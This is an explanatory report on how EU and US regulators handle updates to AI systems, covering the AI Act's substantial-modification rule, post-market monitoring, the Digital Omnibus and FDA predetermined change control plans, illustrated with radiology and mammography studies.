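# Alternatives to repeated pre-market conformity assessment for AI systems

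## What conformity assessment is and why updates strain it

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The European Union applies it to lifts, toys, machinery and medical devices, and its newer rules extend it to some artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The procedure suits products that stay the same after they leave the factory, but machine-learning systems often change because their makers retrain them on new data and the conditions in which people use them keep changing. Regulators and companies have therefore tried replacing some repeat assessments with alternatives such as changes agreed in advance, continuous audits or supervision while the system runs.

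### Who sets the requirements and who checks them

The requirements come from outside the company that makes the product. They can appear in documents such as standards, regulations and contracts, according to ISO, the international standards organisation. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, sets broad requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software and many medical devices, do not yet apply. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists what such a system will need: risk management, sound data, technical documentation, automatic logs, clear information for the organisations that use it, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

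The maker assembles the evidence, most of which goes into a technical file containing a description of the system and its training data, a risk analysis, test results and a plan for monitoring after release. The maker must choose the test metrics and pass marks before testing. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and later modifications.

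The maker, a customer or an independent organisation then has to judge the evidence. BSI, the British standards body, calls these first-, second- and third-party assessment. Product law mostly uses the first and third. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the maker checks its own file, signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and puts the CE mark on the product. Makers will self-assess their systems for most of the sensitive uses that the AI Act lists, including education, employment and law enforcement.

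In the EU, third-party assessment is done by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. The maker chooses a notified body and submits its quality system and technical file. If satisfied, the notified body issues a time-limited certificate, audits the maker periodically, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product stops meeting the requirements, as Serban and colleagues explain.

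Under government approval, a public agency itself decides whether a product can be released, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices. On the FDA's widely used 510(k) route, a maker must show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. All these procedures are forms of up-front review, meaning any check that a product must pass before release.

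### One imaginary system, assessed twice

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual stages with a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs on chest CT scans. The maker collects scans and has experts label them. It trains a model on one part of the collection and tests it on another, ideally adding scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. A notified body in Europe, or the FDA in the United States, reviews the results. Hospitals then install the program, and the maker collects and analyses data on how it performs, which is called post-market monitoring.

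Suppose two years later several hospitals buy new scanners, and the program starts to miss clots. The maker retrains the model on scans from the new machines and finds that it works better on them. The program has the same purpose and screens, but the reviewer has not examined the retrained model. If the law treats the change as substantial, the maker must complete another assessment before releasing the new version. In the EU, a substantial change is roughly an unplanned one that may affect compliance, or one that gives the program a new intended purpose. Until the assessment is complete, the hospitals must keep using the weaker version or switch the program off.

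The second assessment matters even when the maker already knows that the new model is better on the new scanners, because the update may have made it worse elsewhere. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with models trained to spot a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, using data from three American hospitals. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained at the National Institutes of Health scored only 0.645 on patients from a Boston hospital. Retraining on 5,000 Boston cases raised that to 0.883 but lowered the model's score at the original hospital from 0.835 to 0.691.

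The same thing happened in all six pairings of hospitals, and the average loss at the old site (0.176) was more than twice the average gain at the new one (0.075). Wu and colleagues retrained without any precautions against forgetting. González and colleagues describe methods that reduce it, such as mixing stored older cases into the new training data, but a reviewer can't assume that a maker has used them well. A test on the new scanners alone would have missed the loss at the old site.

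### Why makers freeze their models

A developer can avoid a second assessment by never changing the model. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) report in *Who moved my scan?* that developers turn off learning in many healthcare AI systems at deployment to avoid FDA re-approval. Most approved medical AI devices use these "locked" algorithms, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*.

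Delay and cost both push makers this way. González and colleagues note that in July 2023 only seven of 35 notified bodies on one tracking list offered an audit within a year, and that small companies had particular trouble paying for re-approval. Leal, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Trends in National Artificial Intelligence Governance for Health*, expect bottlenecks in Europe as the same bodies also take on AI assessments.

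The best count of retraining comes from Wu and colleagues, who reviewed FDA documents up to mid-2023. Of 416 AI devices, 101 had at least one reported update, but only six reported retraining on new data. Most of the other updates added functions or marketing claims. The reassessment rule can't fully explain why retraining was so rare, because makers also needed FDA authorisation for the new functions and still added them. Wu and colleagues suggest that makers have less financial reason to retrain, since a new feature helps sell a device, while retraining means paying for data, expert labels and computing and may bring in no new customers. A lighter procedure would therefore remove only part of the reluctance to retrain. The count predates the FDA's December 2024 final guidance on changes agreed in advance.

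A frozen model can lose accuracy through drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how those inputs relate to correct answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses the standard terms data drift for the first, as when a hospital's patients grow older, and concept drift for the second, as when doctors redefine a disease. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares ways of maintaining a prediction model over nine yearly windows, from 2010 to 2018. Without updates, the model gradually lost accuracy after 2012. Regular retraining gave the best average accuracy at the highest cost, and a policy with far fewer updates showed similar recoveries in accuracy. Periodic recalibration, which adjusts the model's stated probabilities, reduced their average error but made that error vary more from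 year to year.

People often cite a 91% rate for such decay, from a study in which Vela and colleagues tested 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this as the share of medical products that will degrade, and treats drift as a risk to monitor for. It also advises finding the cause before retraining, since the fault may lie in a scanner or in how a laboratory stains its samples.

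### What a version number leaves out

The result of a review usually applies to a named version of a product. This works if that version behaves the same everywhere and if small changes to it have small effects. There is good evidence from breast screening against both assumptions.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested one version of Google's mammography AI in British screening services. It flagged 6.3% of women for recall for further tests on an older model of X-ray machine, and 10.9% on a newer model from the same manufacturer. The team later ran it at 12 London sites without affecting care, using a score threshold based on scans from 2016. In 2023 that threshold produced recall rates of 11.3% and 12.3% at the two services involved, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

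The model ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 both times, but the cut-off no longer fitted the images. After the team moved the cut-off, the AI's recall rate at the first service fell to 6.7%. Part of that fall may reflect a different mix of women from week to week, but changing one setting, without retraining the model, still altered how many healthy women the system would have called back.

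Hospitals also change the equipment that produces the AI's input. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) found that an AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, even though nobody had changed the AI. Such upgrades are routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 British machines of seven models and found between two and seven software versions in use for each model.

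The effect of an upgrade is hard to predict. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) trained several models to identify breast cancer from ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness, then tested them on data from the old and the new imaging software. Two models did better with the new software, and a third got worse, its AUC dropping from 0.894 to 0.847.

Large language models, the general-purpose text systems that companies rent from outside providers, may change even when their names stay the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked such models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose pitches were identical except for the founder's name and university. In September 2025 the models favoured founders from elite universities. A year later, only one of the four original models was still available under its old name through the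 same route, and its bias had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The successor models showed the same bias to differing degrees, so the first audit's findings still held for the direction of the bias but not for its size.

Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes, and a model's replies gave no sign that it had changed. If a company builds a regulated product on a rented model, the product's behaviour can therefore change while the company's own code stays the same.

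### What an alternative can change

Schemes that replace repeat assessments differ first in what the reviewer examines, which may be the finished product, a planned change, or the developer. In ordinary conformity assessment, the reviewer examines the finished product. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves a list of future modifications along with the device, and the maker can then carry them out without a new application. A reviewer who assesses the developer looks at the company's testing, staff and record, and relies on them for products that don't exist yet.

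The timing of reviews can change separately. A review can take place before release, at fixed intervals, after an event such as a new scanner or a rise in errors, or more or less continuously. Leal and colleagues found regulators in the United States, Britain, Canada, Singapore and China all moving from a single check at market entry towards oversight throughout a product's life. India and Zambia still have no specific route for AI devices that keep changing.

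Schemes also differ in who can stop the system, and how fast. Under the AI Act, the maker must correct or withdraw a product that no longer complies, and a notified body can suspend the product's certificate, but both act only after they learn of a problem. They learn of problems through post-market monitoring, sometimes months late. Real-time supervision is oversight of a system while it operates, by someone who can promptly correct, restrict or stop it. For the clot detector, a quarterly report on missed clots is monitoring, while a radiologist who reads every scan alongside the program and can overrule it or turn it off provides real-time supervision.

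The difference matters most where no human checks each result. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals lose their usual audits once radiologists stop reading the scans, and that too few people report device failures for those reports to replace the audits. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the scans the AI passed as normal.

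Reviewing an update after release instead of before can expose people to its errors, but reviewing it before release can delay its improvements. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography AI, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations in which radiologists had found 737 cancers. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 58 cancers that the older one had scored lower, but it gave a lower score to 11 that the older one had scored highest. It also gave the highest score to more of the examinations in which radiologists had recalled a healthy woman (963, against 774 for the older version).

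A reviewer who held back the newer version would have delayed the better scores for those 58 and the worse scores for the 11. Releasing it immediately would have let both through, leaving the 11 to be found during later supervision. That can take time. Kelly and colleagues found that recall rates varied so much from week to week, and cancers were so few, that even a team watching closely had trouble telling drift from chance.

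## The EU AI Act: reassessment after substantial changes

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight, or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. As Ferrario argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the first assessment in effect fixes the system's identity, and a substantial modification turns it into a different system in law.

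Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if the maker sells no more copies and only the existing customer keeps using it. The European Commission's *Article 43* page also contains an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after release. A change to such a system is not substantial if the maker had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical file.

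The Act's preamble sets a lower threshold for reassessment than its articles do. Article 3(23) covers a change if compliance "is affected", while the European Commission's *Recital 128* page covers changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it. The difference matters for retraining because almost any retrained model may be less accurate for some group of people, even when the maker's tests show that it still meets every requirement.

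A new assessment can reuse some of the work from the earlier one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators and companies, cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Under the guide, a maker doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects of the product that the change doesn't affect. The maker of the clot detector would have to test the retrained model's accuracy again, but could probably reuse its documentation of how the program logs results.

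### Who carries out the new assessment

For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or exam marking, the maker assesses its own system. It also decides whether a change is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment without having to wait for a notified body. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, may disagree later.

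The Act treats biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, more strictly. Their makers may self-assess only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards written to match the law) or substitute specifications from the Commission. If they have not, or if none are available, a notified body must assess the system, or a market surveillance authority if the system is for the police, immigration or asylum services. The standards are late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that only the standard on quality management had been through public consultation, and that the other main ones were still working drafts.

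AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in that product's law. Medical device law requires a notified body for devices above the lowest risk class, as Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. For other products, whether a notified body is required depends on the product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that adding an AI safety component doesn't by itself require a maker to use a notified body. If the product's own law lets the maker self-assess by following standards, the maker can still do so if it also follows standards or specifications covering the AI requirements.

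The queues and fees described earlier therefore mainly affect medical devices and other products that need a notified body. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to the rest of Annex III, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### A bug fix and a planned retraining

A bug fix usually needs no new assessment. CERRE notes that the Blue Guide allows makers to treat software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. For example, if the clot detector crashes when it opens very large scans, correcting the code that loads them is maintenance. If the fault lay in how the program adjusts the brightness of each image, the correction could shift every patient's score, and the maker would have to check whether the program still met its accuracy requirements. Ferrario and Hatherley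 (2026), in *Update Opacity*, apply the same test to upgrades of operating systems and software libraries. They say the maker must always record these upgrades, but that they trigger reassessment only if they were unplanned and affect compliance.

Planned retraining is a harder case because lawyers and researchers disagree about which systems the exception for pre-determined changes covers. Recital 128 explains "learn" as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which describes a program that adjusts itself in use. It isn't clear that this includes the clot detector, which stays fixed in the hospital while its maker retrains a copy and ships it as a new version.

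Ferrario and Hatherley limit the exception to learning systems but include periodic retraining if the maker defines the permitted updates and expected shifts in performance beforehand. Writing alone, Ferrario reads the recital more broadly, as covering every modification that the maker determined and had assessed in advance. CERRE ties the exception to systems that continue to learn, and its example is online learning, in which a system adapts to feedback from its users. But it also concludes that when a maker recalibrates a hospital risk score under a plan declared in advance, the update is probably not substantial.

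The dispute matters less because the definition in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the maker foresaw or planned in the first assessment, whatever the kind of system. A planned retraining of a locked model can therefore avoid reassessment without relying on the exception. The weakness of this argument is that it makes the exception almost redundant, so some authorities will probably resist it. The definition also doesn't specify how precisely the maker must have foreseen the change, whereas the exception requires a description in the technical file. A maker would be safer describing its planned retraining as the exception requires, even if its model is locked.

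CERRE points out that even changes made under a documented plan must stay within the bounds of the original risk assessment. The X-ray model that Wu and colleagues retrained lost accuracy at its original hospital, so it would have fallen outside a plan that ruled out such a loss, even if the maker had planned the retraining.

Retraining without a plan requires a judgement about compliance. CERRE imagines a retailer that regularly retrains its hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data are of the same kind, but the tool's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change slightly. The Act's requirements cover bias, so even a small change could matter legally, but CERRE doesn't give a firm answer.

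CERRE's hospital example also shows that an update can be harmless under the legal test and still cause problems. The recalibrated risk score feeds two other AI systems, one that suggests doses of anaesthetic and one that decides when to warn nurses about a patient after surgery. The update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients but also changes what a "high" score means, so the other two systems may now receive inputs unlike those their makers tested them on. The warning system could get worse even though nobody has modified it. Article 43(4) applies to one system at a time and does not clearly address risks that arise from the interaction between systems.

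### A new underlying model and a new purpose

When a product runs on another company's general-purpose model, replacing that model with a newer one can change nearly everything the product does. CERRE gives the example of a vendor that replaces the model in its hiring tool and significantly changes the tool's accuracy. In CERRE's view, whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the replacement or the exception for learning systems applies.

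The exception fits poorly because a tool doesn't "continue to learn" when its vendor replaces one model with another. The vendor could instead include the swap in the first assessment, with tests that any replacement must pass. That would be credible for a minor new version, but much less so for a model that doesn't exist yet, because the tests may not cover its new abilities and faults. An unplanned swap that shifts accuracy as much as in CERRE's example should count as substantial. The vendor may not choose the timing, because, as Facchini found, some providers change or retire models with little or no notice. The Act has separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, but these don't determine whether the hiring tool needs reassessment.

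AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out in several steps with outside tools such as email or a database, raise a related problem because some adjust their behaviour as they go. Nannini and colleagues ask when such adjustment becomes a substantial modification rather than the expected behaviour of the assessed system. They found no official guidance on this as of early 2026. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its maker can't trace. This is stricter than the reassessment rule, since a maker that can't tell what has changed can't show that the system complied in the first place.

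A new intended purpose is the clearest of the four cases. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool that the vendor had assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. This is very likely a substantial modification, which makes the retailer the legal provider of a new high-risk system that it must assess. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must supply the retailer with documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing.

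CERRE leaves open whether two smaller extensions would count as substantial changes. The retailer might still use the tool only for outside applicants but extend it to all its vacancies, or it might lower the shortlisting score through the vendor's settings page. The changed cut-off in the British breast-screening study is a good reason to take settings seriously.

*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on compliance duties is to follow. CERRE wants the later guidelines to give examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, and to exclude routine updates. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from such a reading, gave support or input for CERRE's series. But CERRE also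 suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Without such a check, a maker could replace most of a system piece by piece and never reach the threshold.

### What monitoring adds

The European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

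Monitoring covers a gap in the reassessment rule. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment only when the system itself is substantially modified. If hospitals buy new scanners and the frozen clot detector starts to miss clots, the article requires no new assessment because the detector hasn't changed. Only monitoring would alert the maker, which must then correct the program, and the correction may need a new assessment.

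Monitoring can't replace that assessment, because it needs a standard to measure against. The first assessment sets the intended purpose and the required performance, and monitoring checks whether the system still meets them, as Ferrario describes. Monitoring also starts only once people are exposed to the system, and the maker runs it. An assessment by the maker is no more independent, but it comes before the new version is released.

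Users may need to hear about changes that trigger neither a reassessment nor an alarm. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where a user can't tell why the same input now produces a different output. A doctor who has learned over months when to trust a program may keep relying on habits that suited the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley propose sorting a system's measured performance into levels. In their simplest example, the system stays at the top level while its accuracy is above 0.9, and a drop below that calls for action. A second, finer threshold would determine when to tell users about a change within a level. The proposal is theoretical, but it addresses a real omission, since telling users about every update would make the important ones easy to miss.

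The Commission does not appear to have issued the template for monitoring plans that the original Act called for by February 2026. The Omnibus then removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template and required it to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. The EU says it made this change so that makers are free to design monitoring that suits their own organisation. Authorities may therefore find it harder to compare different makers' results.

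The start date of the monitoring duty for AI in regulated products is also unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Omnibus set later dates for the high-risk requirements but not for Article 72. If that reading is right, the duty has little practical effect for now, because makers would have to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, and the rules that define a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

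### The Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk requirements for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union explained that standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. The Omnibus did not change the reassessment rule in Article 43(4).

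The new dates matter for updates because the Act treats older systems differently. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it may go on selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements. It loses this protection once it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private company could thus release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules indefinitely by never significantly changing its design. This gives makers another reason not to redesign their models, even though other parts of the Act are meant to accommodate planned changes.

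The Omnibus is also meant to reduce duplicate duties for makers who must follow both the AI Act and an older product law. The Commission may limit specific duties under the AI Act where the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, which must name the systems and duties concerned. For medical devices, this could remove some repeated work on matters such as risk management and technical documentation. Freyer and colleagues stress that the relief isn't automatic and depends on what those rules contain.

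The Commission's power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It does not cover Article 43 on conformity assessment or Article 72 on monitoring, so the Commission can reduce what a maker must prove about a medical device but can't use this power to waive reassessment after a substantial modification.

### Change plans for medical devices

A medical device must also comply with medical device law, which separately requires reassessment after a "significant change". An update that needs no new assessment under the AI Act because it was pre-determined could still need a notified body's approval under medical device law.

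In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans, like those the US FDA already approves, to EU medical device law. Under the same package, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Parliament and the member states considered this exemption for the Omnibus but chose the narrower power to limit duplicate duties. They could still return to the exemption in the medical device reform.

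The change plans are not yet law. Parliament's health committee has produced a draft report with amendments, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both still adopt the reform. As of late August 2026, Freyer and colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028 and warn that lawmakers could heavily revise the proposal or drop it.

They object mainly that a plan covers only changes the maker can anticipate when applying, and makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate them. A plan suits a diagnostic model that its maker will retrain on scans from new machines, but not a model that keeps learning from whatever data it receives or an agent that consults a medical database that changes every day. Freyer and colleagues add that, in the American experience, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

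The objection is right about the limits of plans, but it isn't a strong reason to reject them. Makers can foresee the need to retrain a model for new equipment or a changing patient population, and frozen models decay without such updates. If nobody could describe a change in advance, nobody has assessed its risks, so there is a good case for reviewing it before patients depend on it. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, themselves welcome the plans as a partial improvement. They ask the Commission to define what evidence and monitoring a maker needs for a software change outside its plan, and when such a change should trigger reassessment.

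## The FDA's plans for changes agreed in advance

American law already allows the predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) that the EU is considering for medical devices. A plan lists future changes for the FDA to approve along with the device and explains how the maker will test each one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the American plan as the most developed reference point for Europe's rules on pre-determined changes.

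### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Without such a plan, a maker that significantly changes a device normally has to file again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The maker submits a new 510(k) if the device reached the market by that route, or a supplement if the device is high-risk and needed full premarket approval.

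Congress gave these plans a specific legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change needs neither a supplemental application nor a new premarket notification if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements, instructions for users and a duty to give notice if the device doesn't work as the plan intended. The section covers every type of device, with or without software, as FDA staff pointed out in a webinar.

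The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and authorised the first plan for an AI device later that year. It issued the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the final version kept closely to the draft on which changes qualify and what a plan must contain. The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises that version. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker can propose a different approach that satisfies the law.

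### What a plan contains

Under the 2024 guidance, a plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and its expected effect on the device's performance. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should also state how often it expects to release updates, whether a person or the software will apply them, and whether every customer will get the same version. For the clot detector, the maker might write that it will retrain the model once a year on scans from additional CT scanners and send the same version to every hospital.

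The modification protocol explains how the maker will produce and test each change. It first describes how the maker will collect and label new scans and check that they represent the patients the device is meant for. The maker must keep the test scans away from the people developing the model, and the test scans should generally come from different hospitals than the training scans. If the maker plans to reuse test scans across updates, it should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about them. Otherwise the model could gradually get better at that test without getting better at finding clots.

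In the protocol, the maker also identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.

The maker sets the performance tests' measures, pass marks and statistical methods in advance. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If it compared only with the most recent version, small losses could add up. If each update could be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could all pass and together lose ten points. Comparing with the original therefore partly addresses CERRE's concern about many small updates.

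The pass marks may not settle whether a new model is an improvement. González and colleagues point out that neither the American nor the European rules define improvement when a model is better for some patients and worse for others. They want makers to define it before approval, including how much weight each measure will carry.

Finally, the protocol describes how the maker will release an update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA suggests that makers consider whether they could return devices to the previous version if something goes wrong. It also recommends telling users when an update changes the device's performance, which would help with the "update opacity" that Ferrario and Hatherley describe.

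The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the planned tests address them. The maker compares the original device with versions that each contain one change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. The FDA also asks makers to consider testing an updated device alongside other equipment that uses its output. Such a test could catch the problem in CERRE's example of the recalibrated hospital risk score.

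The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device, and must find that the device would meet the usual legal standard with each listed change. If the maker and the FDA can't agree on the plan, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorised. For a device that needs full premarket approval, the FDA must reject the plan if it finds that the maker's production methods or controls break its quality rules. For a 510(k) device, the FDA may reject the plan in some cases where such violations could seriously endanger health.

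### Which changes qualify

A plan covers changes that would otherwise need a new application. The FDA considers three kinds of change generally suitable for a plan. First, the maker can retrain the model on new data of the same type to improve its measured performance. Second, it can make the device work with new inputs, such as scans from another manufacturer's machine or, within limits, extra information such as the patient's age. Third, it can make certain changes to how the device is used, such as adapting it to a group of patients that the original authorisation already covered but on which the maker had too little data.

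Every change must keep the device within its intended use and maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness. The FDA also generally expects the device to keep the same indications (the conditions and patients it is for), although the agency may allow an exception such as use with an additional component. Devices that update themselves can also have plans, but the FDA suggests that their makers set clear boundaries on what the software may change.

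The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow these limits can be. In one, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The maker retrains the model and finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application to advertise that ability because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another, a maker improves an ultrasound tool's performance in some children and wants to say so in the labelling. The maker needs a new application because the plan didn't mention this change, even though the authorised device already covers children.

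Plans will probably be harder to write for generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images, because a maker has to specify in advance what a good result looks like. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on how it should evaluate such devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

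### Three updates to one device

Suppose the FDA has authorised the clot detector with a plan for retraining it on scans from new scanner models. Under the plan, the retrained program must find more than 85% of clots (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 80% of clot-free scans (its specificity), on the old scanners and the new ones separately. To allow for chance, the whole 95% confidence interval for each measure (roughly, the range of true values that fit the test result) must lie above the limit. For each group of scanners, the maker tests the program on 400 scans with clots and 400 without.

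The first update finds 92% of clots on the new scanners and 91% on the old ones, with specificity of 90% and 89%. The confidence intervals go no lower than about 88% for sensitivity and about 86% for specificity, so the update passes. The maker records the results in its own quality system, updates the labelling, tells the hospitals and releases the new version without needing to ask the FDA.

A later update finds 95% of clots on the new scanners but only 87% on the old ones. Although 87% is above the 85% limit, the confidence interval runs from roughly 83% to 90%, so the maker can't rule out a true sensitivity below the limit. The update fails, even though it is the best version yet for hospitals with new scanners. The maker must record the failure and not release that version.

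As an exception, the maker may run the test again if it investigates and finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself, for instance because someone loaded the wrong scans. Baumhardt notes that the final guidance clarified that only an "unresolvable failure" blocks an update. The exception is reasonable, but the maker carries out the investigation, and a maker that repeats a test often enough will eventually pass by luck. The maker's records of failed tests are therefore important evidence for any later inspection.

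For a third update, the maker trains the program to find tears in the aorta on the same scans. The program finds them as accurately as it finds clots, but the update needs a new application because the plan covers only clots. The FDA gives a similar example of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. An update that lets it also detect a collapsed lung falls outside the plan, even though the new function has the same sensitivity and specificity as the old one.

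A change can also require a new application if the maker departs from the protocol. In another FDA example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different method from the planned one to establish the correct answers for the test. The change therefore needs a new application. Releasing a significant change that doesn't follow the plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can go to court to have the devices seized or their sale stopped. A maker doesn't break the law by deciding not to make a planned change.

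The ordinary rules apply to changes that aren't in the plan, and a minor change may need no application. The maker generally has to ask the FDA before altering the plan itself. In its next application for the device, the maker summarises the updates it has made under the plan, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether those updates were adequate.

Under section 515C, a company that seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan must also use the version from before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application. Without this rule, an update that the FDA had never examined could become the standard for other companies' devices.

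### A real update

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company IMVARIA used a plan to update Fibresolve. This program analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The original version used only the scan. The new version adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). If that information is missing, the program uses the original model.

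The plan required a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The new version also had to be "non-inferior" to the old one on both measures, meaning the test had to rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Original version | New version | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
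| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed, but the improvement was small. It correctly identified three more patients and raised three fewer false alarms, a difference that could be due to chance. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases.

The update shows that a maker can add a new model and new types of input under a plan, so plans can cover more than routine retraining. It also shows how much depends on the pass marks, since with a ten-point margin, an update slightly worse than the original could have passed. The team tested the new version on the same patients whose data had supported the original authorisation. This makes small differences between the two versions easier to detect, but it can't show how the new version performs at other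 hospitals or on more recent scans.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, several of whom work for IMVARIA, write that such improvements could once take years to reach patients and that the plan shortened that time considerably. They don't give dates for the update or compare it with one that went through a new application.

### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have plans, although the counts differ. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. For 2024 alone, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

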